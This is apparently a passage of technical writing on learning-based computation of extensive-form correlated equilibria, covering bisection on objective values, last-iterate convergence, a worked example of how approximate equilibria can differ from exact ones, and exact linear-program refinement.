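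In larger games the required penalty can be very large, which widens the range of payoffs and slows learning. Bisection on the objective value avoids this by testing, for each target value, whether the mediator can meet it without giving any player a reason to deviate.

With some learning rules for zero-sum games, both the latest strategies and their averages approach an equilibrium. The mediator's latest strategy then does so too, which is convenient when a neural network represents the strategy, because averaging networks is difficult. Combined with deep reinforcement learning, the method produced a mechanism for a sequential auction.

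Finding the best EFCE is still hard for learning methods in trees with chance moves, where the mediator's graph and strategy μ can both be exponentially large.

### Small errors and large payoff differences

In an EFCE with error ε, no player can gain more than ε by deviating, but the payoffs can be far from those of any exact EFCE. Suppose the application game has only one signal, and a student of type B gets 4.01 from acceptance instead of 6. The signal can't reveal the student's type, so a student who is told to pick G gains by switching to B whenever the professor might accept. Every exact EFCE therefore has the payoffs (0, 6). But if the mediator recommends G and acceptance, the student can gain only 0.01 by switching, so an error of 0.01 allows payoffs of (4, 10).

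A user who needs certainty can solve the linear program exactly if it fits into memory. If it doesn't, a second linear program may find an exact equilibrium among the plan combinations recorded during a learning run, using one probability for each combination. Cheval and colleagues' algorithm for the NFCE ends with the same step, but the error after an ordinary run is too large for their guarantee, so the second program may have no solution.
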